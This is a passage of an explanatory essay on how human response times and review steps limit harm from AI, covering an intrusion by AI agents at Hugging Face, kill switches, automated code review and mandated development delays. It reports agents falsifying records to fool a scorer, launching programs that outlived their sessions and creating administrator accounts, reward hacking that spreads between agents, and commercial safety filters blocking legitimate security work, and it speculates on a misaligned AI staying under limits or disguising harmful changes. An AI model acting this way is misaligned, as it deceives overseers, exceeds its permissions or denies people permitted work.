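The agents also worked through weekends. The alerts on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all fell on weekends, as did the busiest day of the attack, Saturday 11 July. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports 7,677 actions that day, or one every 11 seconds on average. If such events begin at random times, an organisation that watches its systems for only 40 of the 168 hours in a week will miss the start of about three quarters of them.

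Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) also reports that an AI system sorting through security data flagged the intrusion, and that AI agents then analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. Hugging Face first tried commercial models for this analysis, but their safety filters blocked the work because it contained real attack commands, so it had to switch to a model it could run on its own computers.

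AI can help people notice and understand an attack sooner, but it also makes mistakes. METR's investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read about 1,300 very long records, and it took them some time to catch those agents' errors. In about 7% of the records, the agents under investigation had falsified some of the actions shown. The investigators found only small tests of this falsification, aimed at fooling an automated scorer. If a misaligned AI used it against human monitors, it could delay detection by much more time than a better alarm saves.

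### The race to install a fix

When many organisations share a weakness, each has to fix its own systems, and attackers can target any that are still unfixed. On 21 October 2026, the developers of PHP, which an estimated 70% of websites use, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had found the flaws during audits with OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026).

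Suppose a million sites have such a flaw, and half of the remaining vulnerable sites install the fix every two days. Attackers who have a working method after one day can choose from about 707,000 sites. If they need five days, about 177,000 are left, and after ten days about 31,000. In this kind of race, delaying attackers protects people in the same way as a faster response by site owners.

Word of the PHP flaws leaked early, and many people feared that attackers using AI would move faster than site owners could. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) recounts that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. Limiting access reduces traffic and income, but an organisation can do it quickly and on its own, before it has tested and installed a fix.

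SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) reported that by 26 October, attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers. Working attacks therefore existed within five days, but nobody had reported the mass exploitation that people feared. Most of the supposed attack programs in circulation did not work, which may have given server owners extra time.

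This is encouraging evidence that people can sometimes win such a race, although five days is a short time. An intruder who wants lasting access has reason to stay quiet, and a small shop may take months to discover a break-in. The defenders also had unusual advantages, because researchers found the flaws before any known attack and the publicity gave owners a strong reason to hurry.

### Stops that wait for nobody

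An automatic stop works without anyone having to notice the problem or decide whether it is serious. Stock-market circuit breakers are the best-known example. During most of the trading day, US exchanges pause all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500, an index of large companies, falls 7% below its previous close. They pause again at 13% and close for the day at 20%. Traders can use the pause to work out what has happened.

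Even a short pause can help when the participants are computers. During the Flash Crash of May 2010, an automatic safeguard halted trading in an important futures contract for five seconds. A joint report that year by staff of the SEC and the US futures regulator found that prices steadied soon after trading resumed. The pause was too short for most people to act, but it interrupted the automated selling.

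An automatic stop works only if it measures something closely related to the damage. Knight was buying some stocks and selling others, so its errors could move individual prices sharply without moving the whole index by 7%, and a market-wide circuit breaker would have missed them. The SEC found that the prices of 37 stocks moved by more than 10% while Knight's trades made up over half of their volume. A limit on Knight's own orders would have caught the errors.

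People may also change their behaviour because they know where the limit is. China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016 and suspended it within a week, after it closed the market early on two days. Critics argued that investors rushed to sell before a halt could stop them. A misaligned AI that knew the limit on an account could keep each transfer just below it, so a system needs limits on totals as well as on single actions.

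### Thirty-five seconds after the order

After the break-in, OpenAI introduced stronger ways to stop its own models. It announced Control Room, a system for tracking and stopping AI workloads, on 9 November 2026, according to its *Safety* news page, and published *Managing frontier AI risk* on 18 November. According to a Japanese news report on that publication, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. A job also stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet.

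The 35 seconds cover only t_s, the time to carry out a decision. The table applies the same delay to the three earlier cases, using average rates for Knight and CrowdStrike and the rate on the busiest day for Hugging Face. It assumes that each case had a comparable switch and that the 35 seconds start when the damage starts.

| Case | Damage if someone gives the order at once | Damage if someone gives the order after 30 minutes |
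|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital | $6 million | $313 million |
| CrowdStrike | 64,000 computers | 3.3 million computers |
| Hugging Face | 3 actions by the agents | 163 actions by the agents |

Once the switch works this quickly, nearly all the remaining delay comes from noticing the damage and deciding whether to stop it. On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff considered stopping the test and advised against it, so even a switch that worked in one second would have made no difference that day.

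People understandably hesitate because stopping a test wastes computing time, stopping Knight's order system would have turned away real customers, and most alarms are false. But if a pause costs $10,000 and would prevent a break-in costing $5 million, it is worth ordering whenever the chance of a real break-in is above 0.2%. A responder who waits until a break-in seems likely will therefore wait far too long.

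In June, the test continued because responders were unsure, and OpenAI has since changed what it expects them to do in that situation. Its technical report sets a goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes after a monitor detects worrying behaviour. If the teams that receive a serious alert cannot conclusively show within another 30 minutes that it is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI was also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody responds.

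If everyone met these targets, the whole response would take about an hour. At their busiest pace, the Hugging Face agents could take 320 actions in that time. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. But OpenAI made that estimate after studying this incident, and the next one may look different. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls for safeguards that work as fast as the agents.

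A halt order also has to reach everything that is running. OpenAI reported by 23 July that all work with the responsible family of models had stopped, but it then found another version still in use and shut it down on 29 July. Stopping a model may not stop the programs it has started. METR found that some agents had set up programs to send information to the message board after the agents had finished. During the clean-up, OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that its models had created.

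The switch helps only if someone who controls the AI wants it to stop. An honest company can halt its own misaligned agents, but criminals will not halt agents they are using to cause harm. In the September 2026 campaign against more than 100 companies, each victim would have had to detect and block the agents separately. In an organisation with harmful incentives, the people who control the switch may also see no reason to use it.

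### Damage that a stop cannot undo

Some damage remains however quickly people react. Hugging Face could make the stolen login details useless by replacing them, but it could not take back the private code that the agents had copied. OpenAI cooperated after the break-in and could help find and remove copies, but a criminal who sold the code would have no reason to help. In the extortion attack that Sysdig described, stopping the agent would not have restored the records either, because nobody had the key.

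For this kind of damage, people need to build a delay into the action before anything goes wrong. A cloud provider can keep deleted data for a week before erasing it, and a bank can hold an unusually large transfer for a day. If someone cancels the action during the delay, the loss never becomes permanent. The delay has to be longer than the total time people take to notice a fault, decide what to do and stop it, so a 24-hour hold would not protect the software team that needs 50 hours.

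## What happens when the slow steps are automated

The limits on harm described so far last only while people do the slow steps, and organisations have good reasons to hand those steps to AI. As they do, the limits may barely weaken at first and then weaken quickly, because automating the last hour of human work speeds up a process far more than automating the first.

### Why the brake can release suddenly

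In the software example, a change took 6 hours to write and 4 hours to review and release. Even if writing took no time, the 4 hours of human work would limit the process to 2.5 times its old speed. If AI then cut review and release to 0.4 hours, the limit would rise to 25 times.

Suppose the 4 hours consist of four one-hour steps, and the team hands one of them to a very fast AI each year.

| Human hours left per change | Maximum speedup |
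|---|---|
| 4 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 5 |
| 1 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 25 |
| 0.1 | 100 |

The maximum rises from 2.5 to 3.3 in the first year and doubles from 5 to 10 in the third. After the fourth year, people no longer limit the pace. An observer who saw only the first year might therefore expect slower progress than what follows. Tadepalli's upper limit on automated research also rises steeply. At an elasticity of 0.5, it goes from 100 to 10,000 times the human workforce as the automated share of tasks goes from 90% to 99%.

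Real teams would see a smaller jump, because AI writing also takes time. If AI makes writing ten times faster, cutting review and release to 0.4 hours reduces the total time per change from 4.6 hours to 1 hour and raises the overall speedup from 2.17 to 10.

Damage rises with volume unless the check improves. In the damage example, a reviewer handled 10 changes a week and caught 80% of the harmful ones, which left an expected loss of $1,000 a week. If an automated check handles 100 changes a week and still catches 80%, the expected loss rises to $10,000. To keep it at $1,000, the check has to catch 98%. The share of harmful changes it misses has to fall by the same factor as the volume rises, so a hundredfold increase would require a catch rate of 99.8%.

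Checks could keep up with a higher volume of changes more easily if AI wrote harmful ones less often. If one change in a thousand were harmful instead of one in a hundred, a check that caught 80% of harmful changes would let through the same number at ten times the volume.

It is hard to confirm that a check is this accurate. To be 95% confident that it misses no more than 2% of harmful changes, the team would have to plant 149 of them and see the check catch every one. For a miss rate of 0.2%, the team would have to plant 1,497. The planted changes would also have to resemble the harmful changes that turn up later, which is hard to ensure if an AI is trying to hide them. In the worst case, every change is harmful and gets through. Accuracy on ordinary faults doesn't reduce that harm, which rises tenfold with the volume, from $500,000 to $5 million a week.

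### How far code review has moved to AI

In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, Hao He and colleagues document this shift at one company, using data on 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. The engineers reached it in the tenth month.

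| Measure | Before the goal | End of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 3.1 |
| Developers who review, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Pull requests per reviewer, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated review | 19% | 84% |

Within months of the announcement, automated review covered more pull requests than human review did. The total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, so the number with a written human comment still rose by about two thirds. But the share that no person reviewed rose from 11% to 32%, which means about nine times as many pull requests went without human review.

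The company's delays then shrank, although careful review got no faster. At the worst point in 2025, the slowest tenth of merged pull requests took 66 hours or more from first commit to merge. This figure fell in 2026, but for pull requests with written human comments it was still about 73 hours, compared with 63 before the surge. The company kept pace by letting work bypass human review, according to He and colleagues. A manager who looked only at the overall delay would have thought the bottleneck was gone.

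The share of changes that developers later reverted (undid) fell slightly. This is encouraging, because careless review should have raised it. But the volume of changes tripled, so the number of reverted changes also rose about threefold. The researchers also warn that counting reversals misses many defects and incidents. The company had unlimited budgets for AI tools and unusually enthusiastic management, so the shift there was probably faster than at most firms.

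A survey by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, is a wider but weaker source. Kerner (2026), in *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that...*, reports that 47% of the 377 respondents work for organisations that rely on AI agents to review the code those agents wrote. But 82% said that developers still manually review most or all AI code before merging it, so many organisations evidently do both.

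The manual review may not be thorough. According to Kerner, 58% of respondents understood the intent of a change but not every detail, and 11% mostly checked that the code ran and passed its tests. Only 22% said their organisations tracked the defects that reached users, so most could not tell whether switching to AI review had let more defects through. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey and benefits if customers think human review is a bottleneck. An earlier LeadDev report put the use of AI review tools at 28%, up from 17% in 2025, but that figure is not directly comparable with the 47% in this survey because the questions were different.

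Some teams have made the shift deliberately. AI writes about 90% of the code for Anthropic's Claude Code. Qing Wang (2026) explains in *How the Claude Code team does code review* that AI agents review every pull request, and a program called a classifier sorts changes by risk to determine whether each needs zero, one or two human approvals. Changes to some parts of the code always need a person's approval. The team wants most changes to merge with at most one person involved, who can be the author.

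Automating code review is attractive because there are so many changes to review. In Anthropic's main code repository, the number of changes rose from about 2,500 a day in May 2026 to more than 30,000 in September. If each took ten minutes to review, the company would need 625 people reviewing code full time.

From June to September, the Claude Code team more than doubled its merged pull requests, while the share it reverted fell by more than 40%. At exactly double the volume and a 40% lower share, the team would have reverted 1.2 times as many changes as before, a small increase compared with a threefold rise. AI review may not be the only reason the share fell, because the team also tests changes on Anthropic's employees first and can quickly switch off new features that cause problems.

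Anthropic now sells the same arrangement to other companies. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Ship* (2026) describes a tool that reviews and fixes pull requests, and approves routine ones if the customer's written policy allows it. The company warns that the tool may miss bugs and security vulnerabilities.

### Why automation spreads to neighbouring steps

A human check can also disappear when AI does the steps around it. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) treat production as an ordered series of steps and work out which ones a firm would give to AI. If AI does a single step, a person requests the work and checks the result. If AI does several steps in a row, which they call a chain, each result goes straight into the next step and the person checks only the last one.

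One example is a data scientist who defines a question, finds data, builds an analysis, drafts a report and presents it. If AI does the three middle steps as a chain, the data scientist checks the report but not the data or the analysis.

In the model, the expected human time for a chain is

t / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

where t is the time a person needs to request the final output and check it once, and each q is the AI's chance of getting one step right. A longer chain fails more often, so the person has to check more attempts, but each check takes no longer than before.

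Suppose AI already does the analysis and the report, a data scientist spends 20 minutes on each attempt, and 90% of attempts succeed. The expected time is 20/0.9, or 22.2 minutes. Finding the data by hand takes the data scientist another 10 minutes, for a total of 32.2. If AI also finds the data, and is right 90% of the time, the expected time falls to 20/(0.9 × 0.9), or 24.7 minutes.

The firm saves 7.5 minutes by dropping the human step, even if the data scientist is better than AI at that step on its own. Having AI find the data and then checking it separately might take 13.3 minutes, compared with 10 minutes by hand. Chaining the steps saves time because it avoids the separate check.

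With these numbers, adding the step is worthwhile once AI finds the right data more than 69% of the time. A firm would keep the human step as AI improved from 60% to 68%, then remove it at 70%. Demirer and colleagues conclude that firms may reorganise abruptly after a long period in which better AI made little difference. A slow start is therefore poor evidence that people will keep the remaining steps for long.

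The formula treats a failed attempt as lost time, because the person notices the failure and has the AI try again. An unnoticed failure could do harm. Suppose a person used to check the data, the analysis and the report separately, and each check independently caught 80% of the errors made up to that point. Wrong data would get past all three checks 0.8% of the time. With only the last check left, it would get through 20% of the time, 25 times as often. The real figure could be higher, because a well-written report can hide bad data.

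A chain can also span two people's jobs. Handing work over takes time, so a firm may combine the jobs and have one person oversee the whole chain. The firm then loses a second person who might have noticed a problem.

Demirer and colleagues compared lists of tasks in many occupations with records of what people use AI for. They found that AI work occurred in runs of neighbouring steps. When similar steps appeared in different occupations, AI was more likely to do the step in occupations where it also did the neighbouring ones. The main weakness is that a GPT model supplied the order of steps in each occupation, so some steps counted as neighbours may not be neighbours in practice.

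Human checks should last longer where the work alternates between steps that suit AI and steps that don't. Demirer and colleagues contrast preparing a lecture, where research, slides and examples come in one block, with tutoring, where a teacher does the same things between a student's questions. They expect even tutoring could switch to AI all at once if AI became good enough to do the whole job.

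### Whether AI judgement is good enough

Some human-paced steps require judgement about what to try next or what to allow. AI is already very good at judging what to try next in research. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave models eight open-ended problems in AI research. The models designed experiments and drew conclusions from them, while a separate coding agent ran the experiments and was the same for every model. The researchers recruited 24 human experts and compared each model with the best human attempt at each problem.

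One model chose experiments more efficiently than the experts. Jaffe and Sherburn count a researcher as twice as efficient as an expert if it reaches the expert's score with half the computing power for experiments run one after another. If an expert-led project had to wait 100 days for such experiments, a project led by a researcher twice as efficient would wait about 50. Better judgement can therefore shorten a delay that looks fixed, even if no single experiment runs faster.

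Models do much worse at judging proposals for making AI safe. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), which is unrelated to TasteVal, models chose between two safety proposals in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people and 50% for guessing. With only 92 pairs, chance alone could move the model's score by about ten points either way, so it may not have done much better than guessing.

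Newer models did no better. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November, two scored near chance and one scored below it (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, 2026).

In TasteVal, a model sees the result of each experiment and can change its plan, but TASTE has no experiment to show which proposal is better. It scores models against the opinions of experts, and other people also disagree with those experts about a quarter of the time. The experts may therefore be wrong in some of the cases where a model appears to be mistaken. But a company has little reason to let a model that scores near chance decide which safety work to trust.

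If this gap persists, AI will take over the work of making AI more powerful before it can reliably judge whether that work is safe. In code review, an AI can run a program to see whether it crashes, but deciding whether a new feature should exist, or whether an odd line is an innocent mistake, is closer to what TASTE measures.

### Errors that reviewers share

A team could try to make up for a weak check by adding more AI reviewers, since copies are cheap. This works well if the reviewers' misses are independent. The table compares that case with one in which all reviewers share a blind spot and miss the same 10% of harmful changes. In both cases, each reviewer alone catches 80% of harmful changes.

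| Number of reviewers | Caught if misses are independent | Caught with a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 96% | 88.9% |
| 3 | 99.2% | 89.9% |
| 5 | 99.97% | 90.0% |

Three independent reviewers would easily exceed the 98% catch rate needed to keep damage constant at ten times the volume. With the blind spot, even a thousand reviewers would catch no more than 90%.

Copies of the same model are likely to share blind spots because they share their training. In the blog post *Claude Reviewing Claude*, the developer paddo (2026) points out that every AI reviewer in Anthropic's process is Claude. In paddo's own records, a different model reviewed 51 changes that Claude had already passed and found a serious bug in 29. This is weak evidence, because it comes from one person's work and paddo may have asked for a second opinion mainly on risky changes. A fairer test would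 also have Claude review the same changes a second time, to see how many of the 29 bugs it would find on its own.

While they work, agents can also learn from each other to reward hack, which means getting credit for a task by cheating instead of doing it properly. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, reports 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated when working alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one.

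Vaid studied agents doing tasks, and reviewers might behave differently. But an AI reviewer usually sees earlier changes and decisions, and if these show that a shortcut was acceptable, many reviewers could start to accept it at the same time. Reviewers whose errors were once independent might then make the same ones. Refusing a bad change may not prevent this, because Vaid found that rejecting the cheat gave little protection and that the habit carried over to new tasks.

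As a partial defence, the Claude Code team has a second agent review each change before anyone opens a pull request. The second agent starts with a fresh context, so it hasn't seen the first agent's work on the task. This should make it harder for a bad habit to spread through the conversation, but it can't remove a blind spot that both agents acquired in training. A team can also use models from different companies, or combine AI review with tests whose results don't depend on the reviewer's judgment.

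### The case for automated checks

Human review may be a low standard to beat. Radiologists found fewer growths later in the day, and code reviewers under pressure approve more and read less. An AI reviewer does not get tired. Anthropic's *AI in the PR review loop* tells customers that every pull request gets the same review passes, whereas the quality of human review varies with the reviewer's workload.

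An AI can also read everything, so it can prevent more harm than human reviewers even if it misses a larger share of the harmful changes it reads. At the company that He and colleagues studied, only 21% of pull requests received a written human comment. If people caught 80% of the harmful changes in those pull requests and none elsewhere, they would catch about 17% of all harmful changes. An AI that reviewed 84% of pull requests and caught only half of the harmful changes in them would catch 42%.

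AI review could also let people spend more of their time on the riskiest changes. Suppose AI checks all 100 weekly changes in the damage example, and the reviewer, who still has time for 10, reads those most likely to do harm. Suppose also that those 10 account for 90% of the potential damage, and that the reviewer catches 80% of the harmful ones the AI misses. The AI would then have to catch about 93% of harmful changes to keep damage at $1,000 a week, compared with 98% without the reviewer.

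This depends on picking the right ten. If they account for only half of the potential damage, the AI has to catch about 97%, and the reviewer's work makes little difference. In the LeadDev survey, 68% of respondents said that reviewers do not consistently know which changes need closer scrutiny. A misaligned AI could also avoid human attention by making a harmful change look routine. Random human checks of supposedly safe changes would make this riskier for the AI, but would use up some of the time saved.

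People who no longer review code may also lose the knowledge they need in an emergency. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that the Claude Code team says nobody keeps a complete picture of the code in mind, and describes a pull request that went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight. If AI review prevents half of failures but engineers take twice as long to stop the rest, the total damage is unchanged.

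Automated checks are therefore easiest to justify for catching honest mistakes that a test can expose, in changes that a team can quickly undo. Most code review probably deals with such mistakes. Automated checks are much harder to justify for catching deliberate sabotage or for reviewing decisions whose consequences take years to appear.

### Delays that people keep on purpose

An organisation that automates a slow step can keep some of the protection it provided by deciding in advance how quickly to automate it. A pilot scheme in Utah takes this approach to medical prescriptions. Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026) reports that, since 5 October 2026, an AI from Nolla Health has been able to issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, which limits the harm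 from any one mistake.

Oversight loosens in stages. A doctor approves every prescription before it takes effect for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions after they take effect for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

If one prescription in a hundred were seriously wrong, doctors would have a 63% chance of seeing at least one such case among the first 100 patients, and a 99% chance among the first 500. If the rate were one in a thousand, these figures would fall to about 10% and 39%. The stages can therefore reveal common errors but would probably miss rare ones. That risk seems reasonable for acne cream but would be too high for a drug that can kill.

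Doctors would be slow to notice a new fault through the later checks. Suppose an update to the AI made one prescription in a hundred harmful, the AI issued 1,000 prescriptions a week, and doctors checked 20 of them. They would take about five and a half weeks on average to find a harmful one, and by then the AI would have issued about 55 harmful prescriptions. The scheme could reduce this danger by returning to full approval after each major update.

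The delay is small, because if a doctor spends five minutes on each of the first 500 patients, the reviews take about 42 hours in total. After that, if the weekly sample stays the same size, the doctor's workload does not grow with the number of patients, so it no longer limits how many prescriptions the AI can issue.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a much more expensive delay. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlines a law that would make leading AI developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The law would also require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause in AI development.

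The effect of such a wait depends on how long the rest of the work takes. The table shows how many generations of models a company could build in a year, assuming it stops all work on the next model during a 90-day wait.

| Days needed to build a model | Models a year with no wait | Models a year with a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 180 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 90 | 4.1 | 2.0 |
| 30 | 12.2 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 36.5 | 3.7 |

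A required wait between generations of AI would restore the kind of limit that automation removes, because the wait does not shrink as AI improves. A company could build at most about four generations a year with a 90-day wait, or six with a 60-day wait, however fast its AI became. The wait would slow development only modestly at first and most if AI research became extremely fast, which is when people would most need the time.

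A company would lose less by waiting than the table implies. People and older models could continue the research, and the company might still sell the new model in the meantime. But companies could weaken the rule by making many small improvements, none of which counted as "much stronger". Ten successive improvements of 10% would make a model about 2.6 times as strong.

The wait helps only if people use the time well. An unauthorised message board was first seen about six weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, but the people who could have stopped the tests never learned how serious the problem was. A 60-day wait would have been long enough to find out if someone had been looking.

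Companies also benefit less from waiting than the public does. Suppose a 90-day wait costs a developer $1 billion and lowers the chance of a $100 billion disaster by two percentage points. The wait prevents $2 billion in expected losses, so it is worthwhile for society. But a developer that would bear only a tenth of the losses from a disaster avoids just $200 million in expected losses by waiting, so it has a financial incentive not to wait.

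Competition makes this worse. A developer that needs 30 days to build a model would fall three generations behind an equally fast rival during a 90-day wait. Ordinary firms face milder pressure. In Chen and Stratton's simulation, fast review leads to 2.8 times as much software output by 2031 as slow review. Developers and ordinary firms would both find it easier to keep a slow step if their competitors had to keep it too, which is an argument for imposing such delays by law. In Utah, the delay is part of a scheme the state approved.

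Amodei's plan may not get that far. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk had backed Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown in September. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. The objection has some merit, because a 90-day wait is easier for a large company than for a new one. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by applying the wait only to the most powerful models.

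A national law would also not reach foreign developers or criminals, and some criminals already run attacks without waiting for human approval. A company with a six-month lead over its nearest unregulated rival could wait 90 days and still be ahead. If the lead were one month, the rival would overtake it during the first wait, and the government would come under pressure to shorten or abandon the delay.
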